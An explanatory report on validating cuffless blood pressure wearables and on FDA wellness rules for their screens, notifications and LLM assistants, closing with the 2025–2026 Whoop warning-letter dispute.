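Most cuffless devices therefore need to be calibrated first with a few readings from an ordinary cuff. The calibration goes out of date as the user ages, changes medication or wears the band differently, but the band keeps showing plausible numbers. Samsung asks users of its watch to recalibrate every 28 days, according to *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring*. A fixed schedule like this relies on the body staying stable between calibrations. *Change Point–Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) questions that assumption because blood pressure can change abruptly. *Assessing the Efficacy of Various Machine Learning Algorithms in Predicting Blood Pressure* describes a year-long study of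 several calibration models, most of which needed frequent recalibration. The most stable one timed the pulse at the toe, which a wristband cannot do.

### The standard for cuffs

The usual accuracy test for automatic blood pressure monitors is ISO 81060-2, now in its third edition (2018, amended in 2020 and 2024). It requires at least 85 people. Testers measure each person's resting blood pressure with both the device and a reference method, in which a trained observer usually listens to the artery through a stethoscope as a cuff deflates.

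The device passes the first criterion if its mean error is no more than 5 mmHg in either direction and the standard deviation of its errors is no more than 8 mmHg. The mean shows whether the device tends to read high or low, and the standard deviation shows how much its errors vary. A device with no bias can still pass when about one reading in 20 is wrong by more than 16 mmHg, which is what happens if its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

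The second criterion averages each person's errors. The standard deviation of those averages can be at most 6.95 mmHg when the mean error is zero, and the limit falls as the mean error grows.

This works well for a cuff, which makes a fresh measurement each time. A band calibrated with the user's recent blood pressure probably starts close to the correct reading. Garrett, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, note that calibrated devices can easily meet the 2018 limits without showing that they can track blood pressure over time.

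### A band that only repeats its calibration

Suppose a band doesn't use its sensor. Each user enters a cuff reading on the first day, and the band displays that number until the next calibration. A week later, testers compare the band's systolic readings, in mmHg, with cuff readings from five people.

| Person | Band (repeats the calibration reading) | Cuff, a week later | Error (band minus cuff) |
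|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 121 | −9 |
| B | 118 | 112 | +6 |
| C | 124 | 119 | +5 |
| D | 131 | 132 | −1 |
| E | 145 | 146 | −1 |

The mean error is 0 and the standard deviation is 6 mmHg, both within the limits. But person A's pressure has risen by 9 mmHg and person B's has fallen by 6 mmHg, and the band showed no change for either.

The band would still pass if tested on 85 people whose pressures vary around their calibration values in the same way. Its error is each person's own variation, so the standard deviation of that error is 6 mmHg regardless of what the sensor measures. The band would also pass the second criterion, because the standard deviation of the participants' average errors could not exceed 6 mmHg.

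Other common statistics also make this band look good. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 60% of its readings are within 5 mmHg of the cuff and 90% are within 10 mmHg. The correlation between band and cuff readings in the table is 0.89, because people who had high blood pressure on the first day mostly still have it a week later. A company could truthfully print all of these figures on its product page.

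The band would fail if people's pressures varied more, say with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. But testing people while they sit quietly, soon after calibration, keeps the variation small. Companies are unlikely to sell a band that ignores its sensor, but a real band can rely too heavily on its calibration. Garrett and colleagues cite a study in which a Samsung watch's readings were systematically biased toward the calibration value.

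### Tests designed for cuffless devices

On 23 January 2026, 17 days after issuing the wellness guidance, the FDA published a draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026). It includes tests that would expose this band's flaws. The draft is for companies that seek the FDA's permission to sell a medical device, so the maker of a wellness product does not have to follow it. The FDA still listed it as a draft in August.

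For a calibrated device that shows blood pressure figures, the FDA recommends three tests, each of which the device should pass separately under the ISO limits:

- **Static test.** The device has to be accurate shortly after setup, with the user seated and at rest.
- **Stability test.** It has to stay accurate for as long as its label promises. If the label promises 28 days, the company tests it again around day 14 and on day 28.
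- **Change test.** It has to be accurate after the user's blood pressure has moved at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the calibration value. At least 30% of the measurements should be large rises and at least 30% large falls.

A band that repeats its calibration reading passes the static test. It also passes the stability test if people's pressures still vary by only 6 mmHg after four weeks. It fails the change test because each systolic error is at least 15 mmHg. If half the changes are rises and half are falls, the mean error could still be zero, but the standard deviation would be at least 15 mmHg, nearly twice the limit.

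The FDA also recommends that a company test the device on at least 85 people aged 21 to 50, and on another 85 over 50 if it intends the device for them. Other groups, such as pregnant women and people with irregular heart rhythms, typically need 85 more each. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of three ranges on the ten-shade Monk scale of skin tone.

A company might instead use IEEE 1708, a standard written for wearable cuffless devices, but the FDA recognizes only parts of it. The agency does not believe one of the measurement methods in the 2014 edition gives valid results, and it recommends the ISO acceptance limits over the IEEE ones. A wellness company that advertises "tested to IEEE 1708" may therefore be relying on a method the FDA has rejected.

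The European Society of Hypertension proposed a broader set of tests in 2023, and *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists six. One checks static accuracy. The others check the device when it is above or below the heart, when medication lowers blood pressure, when the wearer falls asleep, when exercise raises blood pressure, and some time after calibration.

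The position test checks for errors that a seated test can miss. Potail and colleagues describe an optical bracelet that met the ISO limits when people sat with the wrist at heart level. But the standard deviation of its errors rose to about 10 mmHg when people lay down and about 12.5 mmHg when they stood.

For the sleep test, participants wear the device and an automatic cuff for 24 hours, and the test compares the nighttime fall in blood pressure that each one measures. The mean difference between the two falls must be no more than 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg, and the falls must have a correlation of at least 0.70. The correlation requirement is useful because it concerns changes within each person. A band that repeats its calibration reading shows no fall for anyone, so the correlation can't be calculated.

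The FDA has not said whether a wellness company may run only the static test. The guidance's wording seems to allow this, since a seated comparison with a cuff is "manufacturer testing". But if the agency questioned a company's evidence, it would probably compare that evidence with the tests it already recommends for medical devices. A company that shows users a new number every morning for a month after calibration would struggle to explain why it tested only the first day.

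### What recent studies found

The most discouraging evidence comes from Microsoft Research's Aurora project, which Garrett and colleagues review. The project tested wearable blood pressure devices on 1,125 people and compared the results with a model that used only each person's initial calibration and the time of day. The sensor data added little to that model, whether people were resting or going about their day. *Developing technologies to assess vascular ageing* reports that the project's errors already exceeded the accepted limits one day after calibration.

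That simple model is close to the band that repeats its calibration reading, so it is a good baseline to test any new product against. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings* recommends this kind of comparison. A wellness company could run one cheaply, because the comparison needs no data beyond what a validation study already collects.

Two studies from August 2026 are more encouraging. In one, Lee and colleagues tested the CART BP Pro, a ring that users calibrate with a cuff, against a 24-hour cuff monitor. They recruited 84 patients, obtained enough valid data from 63, and chose 35 of those to get the mix of high and low blood pressures that the European test requires. The ring's estimate of the nightly fall in systolic pressure was 1.74 mmHg too small on average, with a standard deviation of 6.47, so it passed. Results for all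 63 were similar.

The ring was less reliable for individuals. For 95% of people, its error in the nightly fall ranged from about −14 to +11 mmHg. Doctors sort patients into four groups by how far their blood pressure falls at night, and the ring put only 18 of the 35 in the same group as the cuff monitor. Each participant wore both devices on the same night, so changes in group from one night to the next can't be the main explanation for the disagreement, though Lee and colleagues suggest that these changes are common and may explain part of it.

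Hongyo and colleagues tested Alysis-001, an algorithm for a wristband that uses the wearer's age, height and weight in place of a cuff calibration. They enrolled 92 patients with hypertension, all on medication, and analyzed data from 78, again using a 24-hour cuff monitor for comparison. The algorithm met all the limits of the sleep test: a mean difference within 5 mmHg, a standard deviation within 8 mmHg and a correlation of at least 0.70. This result is stronger in one respect, because the wristband was not calibrated with a cuff.

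Some of the researchers work for the algorithm's maker, Arblet, but university staff matched the data and did the statistics. The bigger limitation is that the researchers excluded people with very dark skin if the sensor could not get a reliable signal, so the study can't show how the band would perform for them. A company that relied on the study would also fall short of the FDA's recommendations on skin tone.

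*Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* compared a cuffless wrist monitor with home cuff readings in 25 patients. The monitor's systolic readings averaged 4.9 mmHg higher, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Patients took the two sets of readings at different times, so some of that spread is real variation in blood pressure.

Potail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies, covering 15 commercial devices and 974 people, that found an average systolic difference of only 3.42 mmHg. But results varied greatly between studies, and the analysis did not assess the spread of errors, which the ISO standard limits. A 2022 search found 205 commercial cuffless devices, only 11 of which had undergone any validity testing. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* reports that, as of 2026, no consumer cuffless wearable had completed all the applicable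 validation protocols across diverse populations.

Papers about algorithms often report much smaller errors, sometimes about 2 mmHg, and a company might be tempted to cite them as its "peer-reviewed clinical literature". Many of these figures are unrealistically low because researchers typically cut long recordings into thousands of short pieces and sort them at random into training and test sets. Pieces from one person end up in both sets, so the model can recognize the person instead of estimating the pressure.

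Same-day tests can greatly overstate a device's accuracy, as results from Garrett's own research group show. The group combined PPG with a laser measurement of blood flow and trained a separate model for each of 30 people. The average systolic error was 2.26 mmHg on data from the same session, but 9.85 mmHg when 20 of the participants came back several weeks later.

### Whether to show a number, a trend or a score

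The FDA allows a qualifying product to display "values, ranges, trends, baselines, or longitudinal summaries". Because the validation condition covers only values that mimic clinical ones, a company could apparently avoid it by showing an arrow or a score without units. Some companies, including the ring maker Oura, have preferred trends to numbers.

*Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*, an article from the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, argues that showing a vague metric instead of a blood pressure number can be worse for users. People with hypertension will use whatever the band displays to judge whether their blood pressure is healthy, so a validated number is safer for them than an unvalidated, vague metric. Users can also check whether a reading of "128/82" is roughly right with a home cuff, but they have no instrument for checking a "vascular score"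 of 7.

The argument for showing only a trend is that it seems to be a weaker claim than a specific reading. A band that reads 10 mmHg too high every day gives wrong numbers but could still correctly show that blood pressure is falling. Potail and colleagues accept a lower standard of evidence for a wellness product that only shows trends, but they expect its maker to show that the readings move in the right direction under everyday conditions.

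A static test can't show whether a band tracks changes in blood pressure. A band that only repeats its calibration reading displays fairly accurate numbers, but its trend line is useless because it stays flat, and a wearer whose blood pressure was climbing would see no sign of it. So a company that has run only a static test has better evidence for the number on its screen than for the graph underneath, even though the FDA's condition is aimed at the number.

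Averaging can make a trend more reliable by reducing some kinds of error. If the ring's errors in Lee and colleagues' study were independent from night to night, averaging two weeks of readings would cut their standard deviation from 6.5 mmHg to about 1.7, enough to reveal a modest real change. Errors caused by an outdated calibration or the wearer's own arteries would mostly remain. The study can't show which kind of error the ring makes because each person wore it with the cuff monitor for only one day.

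The best-supported display is probably a number with its uncertainty and the date of the last calibration, from a device that has passed a change test. Potail and colleagues describe a statistical method that has already produced reliable error ranges for cuffless estimates in daily life. In the Aurora data, the average systolic error was about 14 mmHg, so a reliable range would be wide.

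## Writing screens, notifications and AI-generated advice

A wristband with well-validated readings can still lose its wellness status because of the words and pictures presented with them. The FDA lists five features, any one of which disqualifies a product, whether it appears in the labeling, the advertising, the user interface or the way the product works.

### Five features that disqualify a product

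The table applies the list to the wristband that estimates blood pressure overnight. The wording in the last column probably passes, though the FDA has not ruled on any of it.

| Disqualifying feature | Example | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| References to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds | A graph with a line at 130 labeled "hypertension" | A graph with the wearer's usual range shaded |
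| Alerts, alarms or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action or medical management | "Book a blood pressure check this week." | "Your readings were higher after three short nights." |
| Treatment guidance intended to inform or direct medical management | "Taking your tablet in the evening may lower these readings." | "Your readings tend to be lower after days when you walk more." |
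| Claims of clinical equivalence, clinical accuracy or medical grade, or of replacing an authorized device | "As accurate as your doctor's cuff" | "An optical estimate for fitness and recovery" |
| Intended-use statements that explicitly target diagnosis, screening, monitoring or management of a disease | "Monitors high blood pressure while you sleep" | "See how sleep and training relate to your blood pressure" |

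Deleting the word "hypertension" from the graph would not be enough, because the line at 130 is still a diagnostic threshold.

A general wellness product can send alerts. In Example 3 of the guidance, the FDA accepts diet software that alerts the user, a family member or even a healthcare provider to unhealthy eating. That software has no sensor and makes no disease claim. A band that sent high blood pressure readings to a doctor would look much more like a product for monitoring patients.

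### Suggesting a health professional

The 2026 guidance lets a wellness product notify its user that evaluation by a health professional "may be helpful". The product may do this when its outputs fall outside "ranges appropriate for general wellness use". The FDA sets four limits on these notifications:

1. They do not name a specific disease or medical condition.
2. They do not describe the output as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
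3. They do not include clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
4. They do not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease or condition.

A few words can decide whether a message passes:

| Notification | Result |
|---|---|
| "Your blood pressure estimates this week were outside the range we use for wellness. Talking to a health professional may be helpful." | Passes |
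| "Your blood pressure estimates this week were outside the range we use for wellness. Talking to a health professional about hypertension may be helpful." | Breaks the first limit by naming a condition |
| "Your blood pressure estimates this week were abnormal. Talking to a health professional may be helpful." | Breaks the second limit by calling the readings abnormal |
| "Your blood pressure estimates this week were above 130/80. Talking to a health professional may be helpful." | Breaks the third limit, because US guidelines use 130/80 to diagnose hypertension |

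The word "elevated" is risky, even though it sounds milder than "abnormal", because US guidelines use "elevated blood pressure" as the name of a category just below hypertension. The phrase "outside your usual range" avoids this problem.

A message can also stay within all four limits and still disqualify the product. "See a health professional this week" names no disease and gives no threshold, but it recommends a specific action, which is second on the list of disqualifying features. The guidance permits telling users that an evaluation may help, so a writer should keep the "may".

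### Choosing when the message appears

The FDA does not define the ranges "appropriate for general wellness use", so developers have to code their own rule. The obvious choice is to use 130/80 without showing it to the user. The third limit seems to allow this, since it concerns what a notification includes. But the list of disqualifying features also covers a product's "functionality", which arguably includes a diagnostic threshold that the app checks every reading against, even if the user never sees it.

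The developer could instead trigger the message when readings depart from the wearer's own baseline. This is easier to defend as a wellness feature, but it works badly for the people who most need the message. Someone whose estimates are around 160/100 every night would get no message, because those readings are their baseline. The feature might also alert someone whose estimates rise from their usual 105/65 to 118/74, which few doctors would think necessary.

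A range drawn from the company's data on healthy users would catch the first person. Its upper limit would probably be close to the clinical threshold, and the company would have to explain why the two aren't the same. This looks like the best of the three options if the company records how it set the range, but the FDA has not endorsed it.

### Colors, comparisons and repeated messages

A qualifying product may relate the ranges, trends and baselines it shows to "sleep, activity, stress, recovery, or similar wellness domains". ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* identifies the limits on such contextual information as an open question.

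The guidance has no rule on color, although in its 2025 letter to Whoop the FDA had objected to a colored gauge. Karow (2026), in a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, calls that objection absurd because most fitness wearables use similar colors, such as Garmin's green, yellow and red heart rate zones and the rings on an Apple Watch. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because orange beside a blood pressure reading might make wearers think something is wrong with them. A red heart rate zone only means that the wearer is exercising hard, and the color of each Apple ring only shows which activity it tracks.

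The point at which the color changes probably matters more. A gauge that turns orange at 130 shows a diagnostic threshold even if it doesn't print the number. The FDA does allow a gauge to show a baseline, for example by changing shade when a reading leaves the wearer's usual range. A designer can reduce the risk further by using shades of a single color, since red and green imply bad and good.

Karow similarly distinguishes "higher," which describes a change from the wearer's baseline and should be acceptable, from "high blood pressure," which suggests a comparison with clinical thresholds. This distinction fits the FDA's acceptance of baselines.

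Comparisons with other people are harder to classify. The FDA permits "ranges" but doesn't say whether these should come from the wearer's own readings or from a population. "Higher than 80% of women your age" doesn't mention a disease or a threshold. But laboratories flag abnormal test results by comparing them with a range from healthy people, so a screen that does the same for blood pressure resembles a lab report. Companies would be safer using such comparisons for sleep or step counts.

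For repeated messages, the fourth limit depends on their purpose, and the FDA gives no maximum frequency. One notification after an unusual week is plainly acceptable. "We'll alert you every morning until your readings come down" is not, because the app is then helping the user manage a condition. An app that sends the same cautious sentence on ten consecutive mornings because the readings stay out of range falls between these cases. Each message is within the limits, but together they look like monitoring. A sensible design would send one message for each sustained change and then leave the information in the app.

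### Assistants that write their own replies

A company can have a lawyer read every sentence on a fixed screen, but not every reply from an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because the assistant composes a new reply each time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the wellness guidance does not address AI, so developers and consumers do not always know whether AI analysis accompanying a wearable falls under the policy.

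The five disqualifying features still apply to text on a screen, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If a wearer asks whether a blood pressure reading of 142/91 means hypertension, an accurate answer names the disease and the threshold, and might also discuss medicines. The FDA has not said whether it matters that the wearer raised the subject, or whether one such reply among a million would disqualify a product. The literal wording of the ban on disease references has no exception for either case.

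Oura offers an assistant called Oura Advisor in the app for its ring. On a help page updated on 3 December 2026, Oura describes it as combining "health-sensing algorithms" with a large language model to analyze the user's data and give personalized advice on sleep, resilience and activity. Oura also states there that the ring is not a medical device and is not intended to diagnose, treat or monitor illness. It asks users to consult a medical professional before changing their medication, nutrition or workouts, even though Oura Advisor itself gives advice on activity.

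Advisor can use health records as well as data from the ring's sensors. *Oura Inc*, a Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services page on which the company describes its work for the agency, explains that users can choose to connect their records, and that their conditions, medications and lab results then help power Advisor. An assistant that has access to a user's diagnosis and prescriptions is more likely to produce a reply about them.

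If a question needs medical guidance, Oura's Advisor may suggest a health professional or Counsel, a separate service with a medical AI and licensed physicians. Oura says prompts to connect may also appear within other features, including Blood Pressure Signals, "depending on your data and trends". If such a feature relies on the wellness policy, a prompt triggered by its readings is hard to distinguish from the notifications described above, so its wording should stay within the same four limits.

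Handing medical questions to another company keeps them out of the wellness assistant only if the two services are separate. Oura advertises Counsel's medical AI on its *Health Radar* product page as working "within Oura Advisor" to interpret lab results and identify symptoms. A footnote on that page describes the Health Radar features as "intended for general wellness purposes only". The FDA could treat the medical AI as a separate function and leave the rest of the app alone. But under Example 7, a medical claim about one function disqualifies the whole product. The FDA would be more likely to treat the medical AI separately if the two services were clearly divided, with separate screens and advertising.

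Google, which sells Fitbit trackers and the Pixel Watch, has a similar assistant called Google Health Coach. Google's help page calls the coach's output "informational guidance, not medical advice" and tells people not to use it for a serious disease or condition. Google was less careful in its launch post, where it wrote that top performers have a team that includes a "medical expert", that everyone should have this, "and now they can" with the coach. That comes close to an implied medical claim, although the post then describes the coach as a "fitness coach, sleep expert and health and wellness advisor". The coach also analyzes medical records for paying subscribers, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026).

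None of this proves that either assistant is outside the policy. That depends largely on what each assistant tells users, and the disclaimers can't determine the answer.

### Why the decision support guidance does not answer the question

The companion guidance that Makary announced in January seems a natural place to look for rules on AI advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals is not a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria set by Congress:

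- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

An assistant for consumers fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional. In the version reissued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. In context, the statement concerns recommendations about disease, so software that gives sleep tips is not necessarily a device.

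Such a device may still fall under enforcement discretion. In its decision support guidance, the FDA refers developers of consumer software to its existing policies, including the general wellness guidance. That guidance doesn't discuss AI, so it doesn't directly address a wearable's chatbot.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce new text or images. The agency said the paper was not guidance and did not change policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

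The main question for a wearable company is which generative AI functions are devices, and which ones the FDA would leave alone under enforcement discretion. The FDA does not explain this in its discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

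The paper still indicates how the FDA thinks about advice. The agency proposes to judge risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting itself with or without a clinician's supervision. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the harm scale, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though the software only provides words.

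Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. A reply becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, so a wearable company may not be able to rely on a standard closing sentence to keep its chatbot within the wellness policy.

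The FDA is also concerned about conversations that move gradually from wellness information to treatment guidance. A wearer might ask why last night's blood pressure estimate was higher and learn that it followed a short night. The wearer might then ask about salt, mention having missed a tablet, and ask whether to take two. Each reply may follow naturally from the one before, but an answer to the last question is treatment guidance. A company that tests its assistant only with single questions would miss this shift.

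According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA may place measurement and signal-processing functions higher on the scale of harm, even when they give no instructions, because users often can't check the result. The same reasoning would apply to a blood pressure estimate from a wristband, which the wellness guidance treats as low risk. The two positions are compatible only because the FDA's discussion paper is about medical devices and the FDA considers the estimate to have a wellness purpose.

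The two documents also give designers conflicting incentives for handling emergencies. For a medical device, the FDA regards both too little and too much escalation as safety problems, and Innolitics reports that an assistant that refuses too many questions would fail part of the proposed testing. The safest way to stay within the wellness policy is to refuse. If a wearer types that they have crushing chest pain, "Call 911 now" is a prompt for specific clinical action, and the guidance has no exception for emergencies. A company should show that message anyway, because the FDA would have little reason to object and a wearer could die without it.

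Lawyers disagree about how soon companies need to react. Crowell & Moring advise companies that have classified their AI tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction, or as subject only to enforcement discretion, to reconsider in light of the agency's "evolving position". That advice is too strong to rest on a paper that changes no policy, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the existing decision support policy also stays the same. But a review is still sensible because the five disqualifying features already apply.

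For now, the cautious design is to give the assistant no access to clinical-looking readings or medical records and to answer medical questions with fixed text. If a user asks whether 142/91 means hypertension, the app could reply that it can't interpret readings medically and that a health professional may be able to help. This design prevents the assistant from discussing the number its user is most likely to ask about. A company that wants its assistant to discuss such readings should consider asking the FDA for written feedback or building the assistant as a medical device.

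## How Whoop's blood pressure feature failed the test and then passed

The FDA has published both its objections to Whoop's Blood Pressure Insights, a wellness feature, and its later decision to drop them. Whoop is a Boston company that sells screenless fitness bands by subscription.

### What the feature did

Whoop launched Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025 and labeled it a beta. The feature came only with the company's top plan, which starts at $359 a year, according to Android Authority's *FDA finally backs down with its blood pressure complaints against this wearable*. That plan also includes an FDA-cleared electrocardiogram feature that detects atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm.

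The user first entered one reading from an ordinary cuff. During sleep, the band recorded heart rate, heart rate variability and the PPG signal. Whoop said in its launch article that movement, stress and caffeine affect readings least at that time. The software combined these data with recovery metrics and demographic factors, and each morning the app showed a systolic and a diastolic estimate, with a range to indicate uncertainty. The estimate stayed the same until the next morning. The app displayed it on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones and graphed trends over a week, a month and six months.

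Whoop said it had trained and validated its model on more than 11,000 users, far more than the 85 people the ISO standard requires. The data covered 32,000 sleep sessions, and Whoop compared the model's estimates with cuff readings taken shortly after waking. But in its launch article, Whoop didn't report the mean error or standard deviation, or whether it had tested the model on people whose data wasn't used in training. The data also average only about three nights per person, which is weak evidence that the band can track one person's blood pressure for months after calibration.

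### Two meetings and a warning letter

Whoop met with CDRH on 15 and 27 May 2025 and sent a letter on 2 June. The company argued that the Cures Act exclusion for wellness software covered the feature because it was not for diagnosing or treating anything. The FDA repeatedly disagreed. Whoop said it would keep selling the feature anyway, and on 14 July the FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2025).

*FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far*, by the law firm Mintz, points out that barely two months had passed since the first meeting and suggests that a competitor may have complained. It offers little evidence for a complaint beyond the wording of the warning letter's opening paragraph.

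The FDA called the feature "adulterated" because Whoop had no premarket approval for it, and "misbranded" because Whoop had not notified the agency through a 510(k). The FDA did not allege that the readings were wrong.

### The FDA's arguments and the replies

The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). On this view, a company that shows users an estimate intends it for diagnosis, whatever the company says. The FDA added that it had cleared other blood pressure products whose makers never mentioned diagnosing hypertension. It also dismissed the difference between Whoop's daily range and a live reading, because ordinary monitors often come with a range too.

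*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) noted that the "inherent" association appears five times in the letter and warned that it would undo much of the wellness category. Oxygen saturation and heart rate are also associated with disease, yet the FDA had created product codes for wellness oximeters and had long left wearables' heart rate alerts alone. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026) made the same point about bathroom scales, since weight is used to diagnose obesity. Will Ahmed, Whoop's chief executive, compared the FDA's position to hiding a wearer's heart rate in case they suspect tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat.

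These replies work well against "inherent association" as a general rule, because almost any body measurement can help diagnose something. They are weaker against the FDA's point about precedent, because the agency had already allowed wellness oximeters but not wellness blood pressure monitors.

The FDA had relied more on a company's claims in its 2021 warning letter to Owlet, which sold a sock that measured babies' oxygen and pulse. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025), the FDA pointed to Owlet's promise to notify parents when readings left preset "safe" zones. The Whoop claims that the FDA quoted included no such promise about blood pressure, and Mintz found none of them especially explicit about a medical use.

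The FDA cited one sentence from Whoop as support: "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep." The agency said a user would conclude that high blood pressure may be causing her poor sleep, but an indicator of poor sleep need not be its cause. The FDA also argued that the Cures Act exclusion did not apply because the feature implied a causal link between blood pressure and wellness. This objection was strange, because an app that links late meals to bad sleep also implies a causal link, and few people would call that app medical.

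The colored gauge was better evidence. The FDA said the colors marked a target blood pressure range, and a target implies that readings outside it are worse. Arnold & Porter compare this with a 2023 warning letter to Abiomed, in which the FDA objected to red and orange alarms. But Abiomed's instructions defined red as "critical" and orange as "serious", so those colors had a much clearer medical meaning.

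Whoop relied heavily on disclaimers in its defense. Ahmed said users had to go through "an in-depth onboarding" and acknowledge that the feature was not for medical purposes (Rehfeldt, 2025, *FDA Warns Whoop on Blood Pressure Feature*). The FDA replied that disclaimers could not outweigh a design whose purpose was to estimate blood pressure. As proof that the disclaimers didn't work, it cited "evidence of individuals using BPI [the blood pressure feature] to monitor their hypertension."

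Karow objected that the FDA did not say how many people did this or how it knew. That criticism is fair, but the FDA used the evidence only to show that the disclaimers had failed, not as a separate reason to call the feature a device. Karow mostly agrees with the FDA about disclaimers in general and thinks Ahmed relied on them too much.

Whoop's website had also listed the feature as an example of "delivering medical-grade health & performance insights". Karow calls this the "fatal phrase" and thinks the dispute might have ended sooner if Whoop had offered to change it in May. That seems doubtful, because the FDA quoted the phrase when describing the product but did not use it in its legal analysis. If every blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic, deleting "medical-grade" would not have helped.

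Finally, the FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is not a low-risk function, so the wellness policy would not cover the feature even if its purpose were wellness. In the agency's example, a person with hypertension gets falsely low readings from the band and feels reassured. A doctor then measures a high value but attributes it to white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by the stress of a medical visit. The person gets treatment late or never, and may have a stroke or heart attack that treatment could have prevented. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the person may have no other sign that the readings are wrong.

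Gonzalez and colleagues replied that wrong oxygen or heart rate readings can also have serious consequences, and that the FDA's guidance accepts some inaccuracy in workout software that makes no disease claims. These points show that the FDA was inconsistent, but not that the risk was small. The risk argument was probably the agency's strongest because it did not depend on guessing what Whoop intended.

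### Whoop's refusal to withdraw the feature

Whoop answered publicly on 15 July that it "respectfully" disagreed. It compared the feature to tracking respiratory rate or heart rate variability, and said it stood by the feature's accuracy, "which the FDA has not questioned". This was true but not very reassuring, because Ahmed himself complained that the FDA had "declined to review all the details".

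In a formal response on 4 August, Whoop told the FDA that it would keep offering the feature. The Boston Globe's *Whoop rolled out a tool that measures blood pressure* (2025) describes the letter, in which the company also argued that regulating the feature went against Kennedy's stated policy of "clearing away regulatory barriers". In June, Kennedy had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

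Companies rarely refuse the FDA as Whoop did. The agency had threatened seizure, injunctions and fines, and Chris Robertson, who teaches FDA law at Boston University, told The Boston Globe that Whoop was "playing with fire". His colleague Frances Miller compared the dispute to the FDA's 2013 warning letter to 23andMe, a genetic testing company that eventually complied. But she would not predict the same outcome for Whoop, because the FDA had since lost staff and Kennedy was promoting wearables.

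Other experts expected Whoop to lose. Mark Gardner, a lawyer who wears a Whoop band, told Healthcare Dive that adding a blood pressure feature without FDA authorization was "just not going to happen". In September, the agency warned the public against unauthorized blood pressure devices, and by then two competitors had FDA permission for their blood pressure features. Karow was also fairly confident that Whoop's appeal to Kennedy would fail, and later admitted being wrong.

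Whoop might have had a case in court. Abeba Habtemariam of Arnold & Porter noted that the Cures Act gives no specific criteria for deciding whether software has a wellness purpose, so a judge might not have accepted the FDA's interpretation. Mintz's lawyers thought Whoop could also argue that it had a First Amendment right to make truthful wellness claims. No court decided either question. Later in 2025, Ahmed described talks with the agency as "constructive", and in January the FDA changed its policy.

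### Which arguments survived the 2026 guidance

The FDA did not mention Whoop in the 2026 guidance, but it took a position on most of the arguments in the warning letter.

| FDA's argument in July 2025 | FDA's position in January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic | An estimate can have a wellness purpose if the product meets the sensor conditions | Abandoned |
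| Linking blood pressure to sleep or other wellness results counts against the feature | Products may relate their readings to sleep, stress and recovery | Abandoned |
| Estimating blood pressure is not low risk | The wristband in Example 7 is low risk if its blood pressure values are validated | Replaced by a validation condition |
| CDRH already regulates blood pressure monitors, so the feature is not low risk | Companies should still consider existing regulation, but Example 7 passes | Kept as advice, no longer decisive |
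| Disclaimers cannot outweigh design | The interface or functionality can disqualify a product, though Examples 8 and 9 give disclaimers some weight | Mostly kept |
| "Medical-grade" suggests a medical purpose | Claims of medical or clinical grade disqualify a product | Kept and made explicit |
| A gauge with colored zones suggests diagnosis | Diagnostic thresholds disqualify a product, but there is no rule on color | Not answered |
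| Some users monitor their hypertension with the feature | There is no rule on what customers actually do with a product | Not answered |

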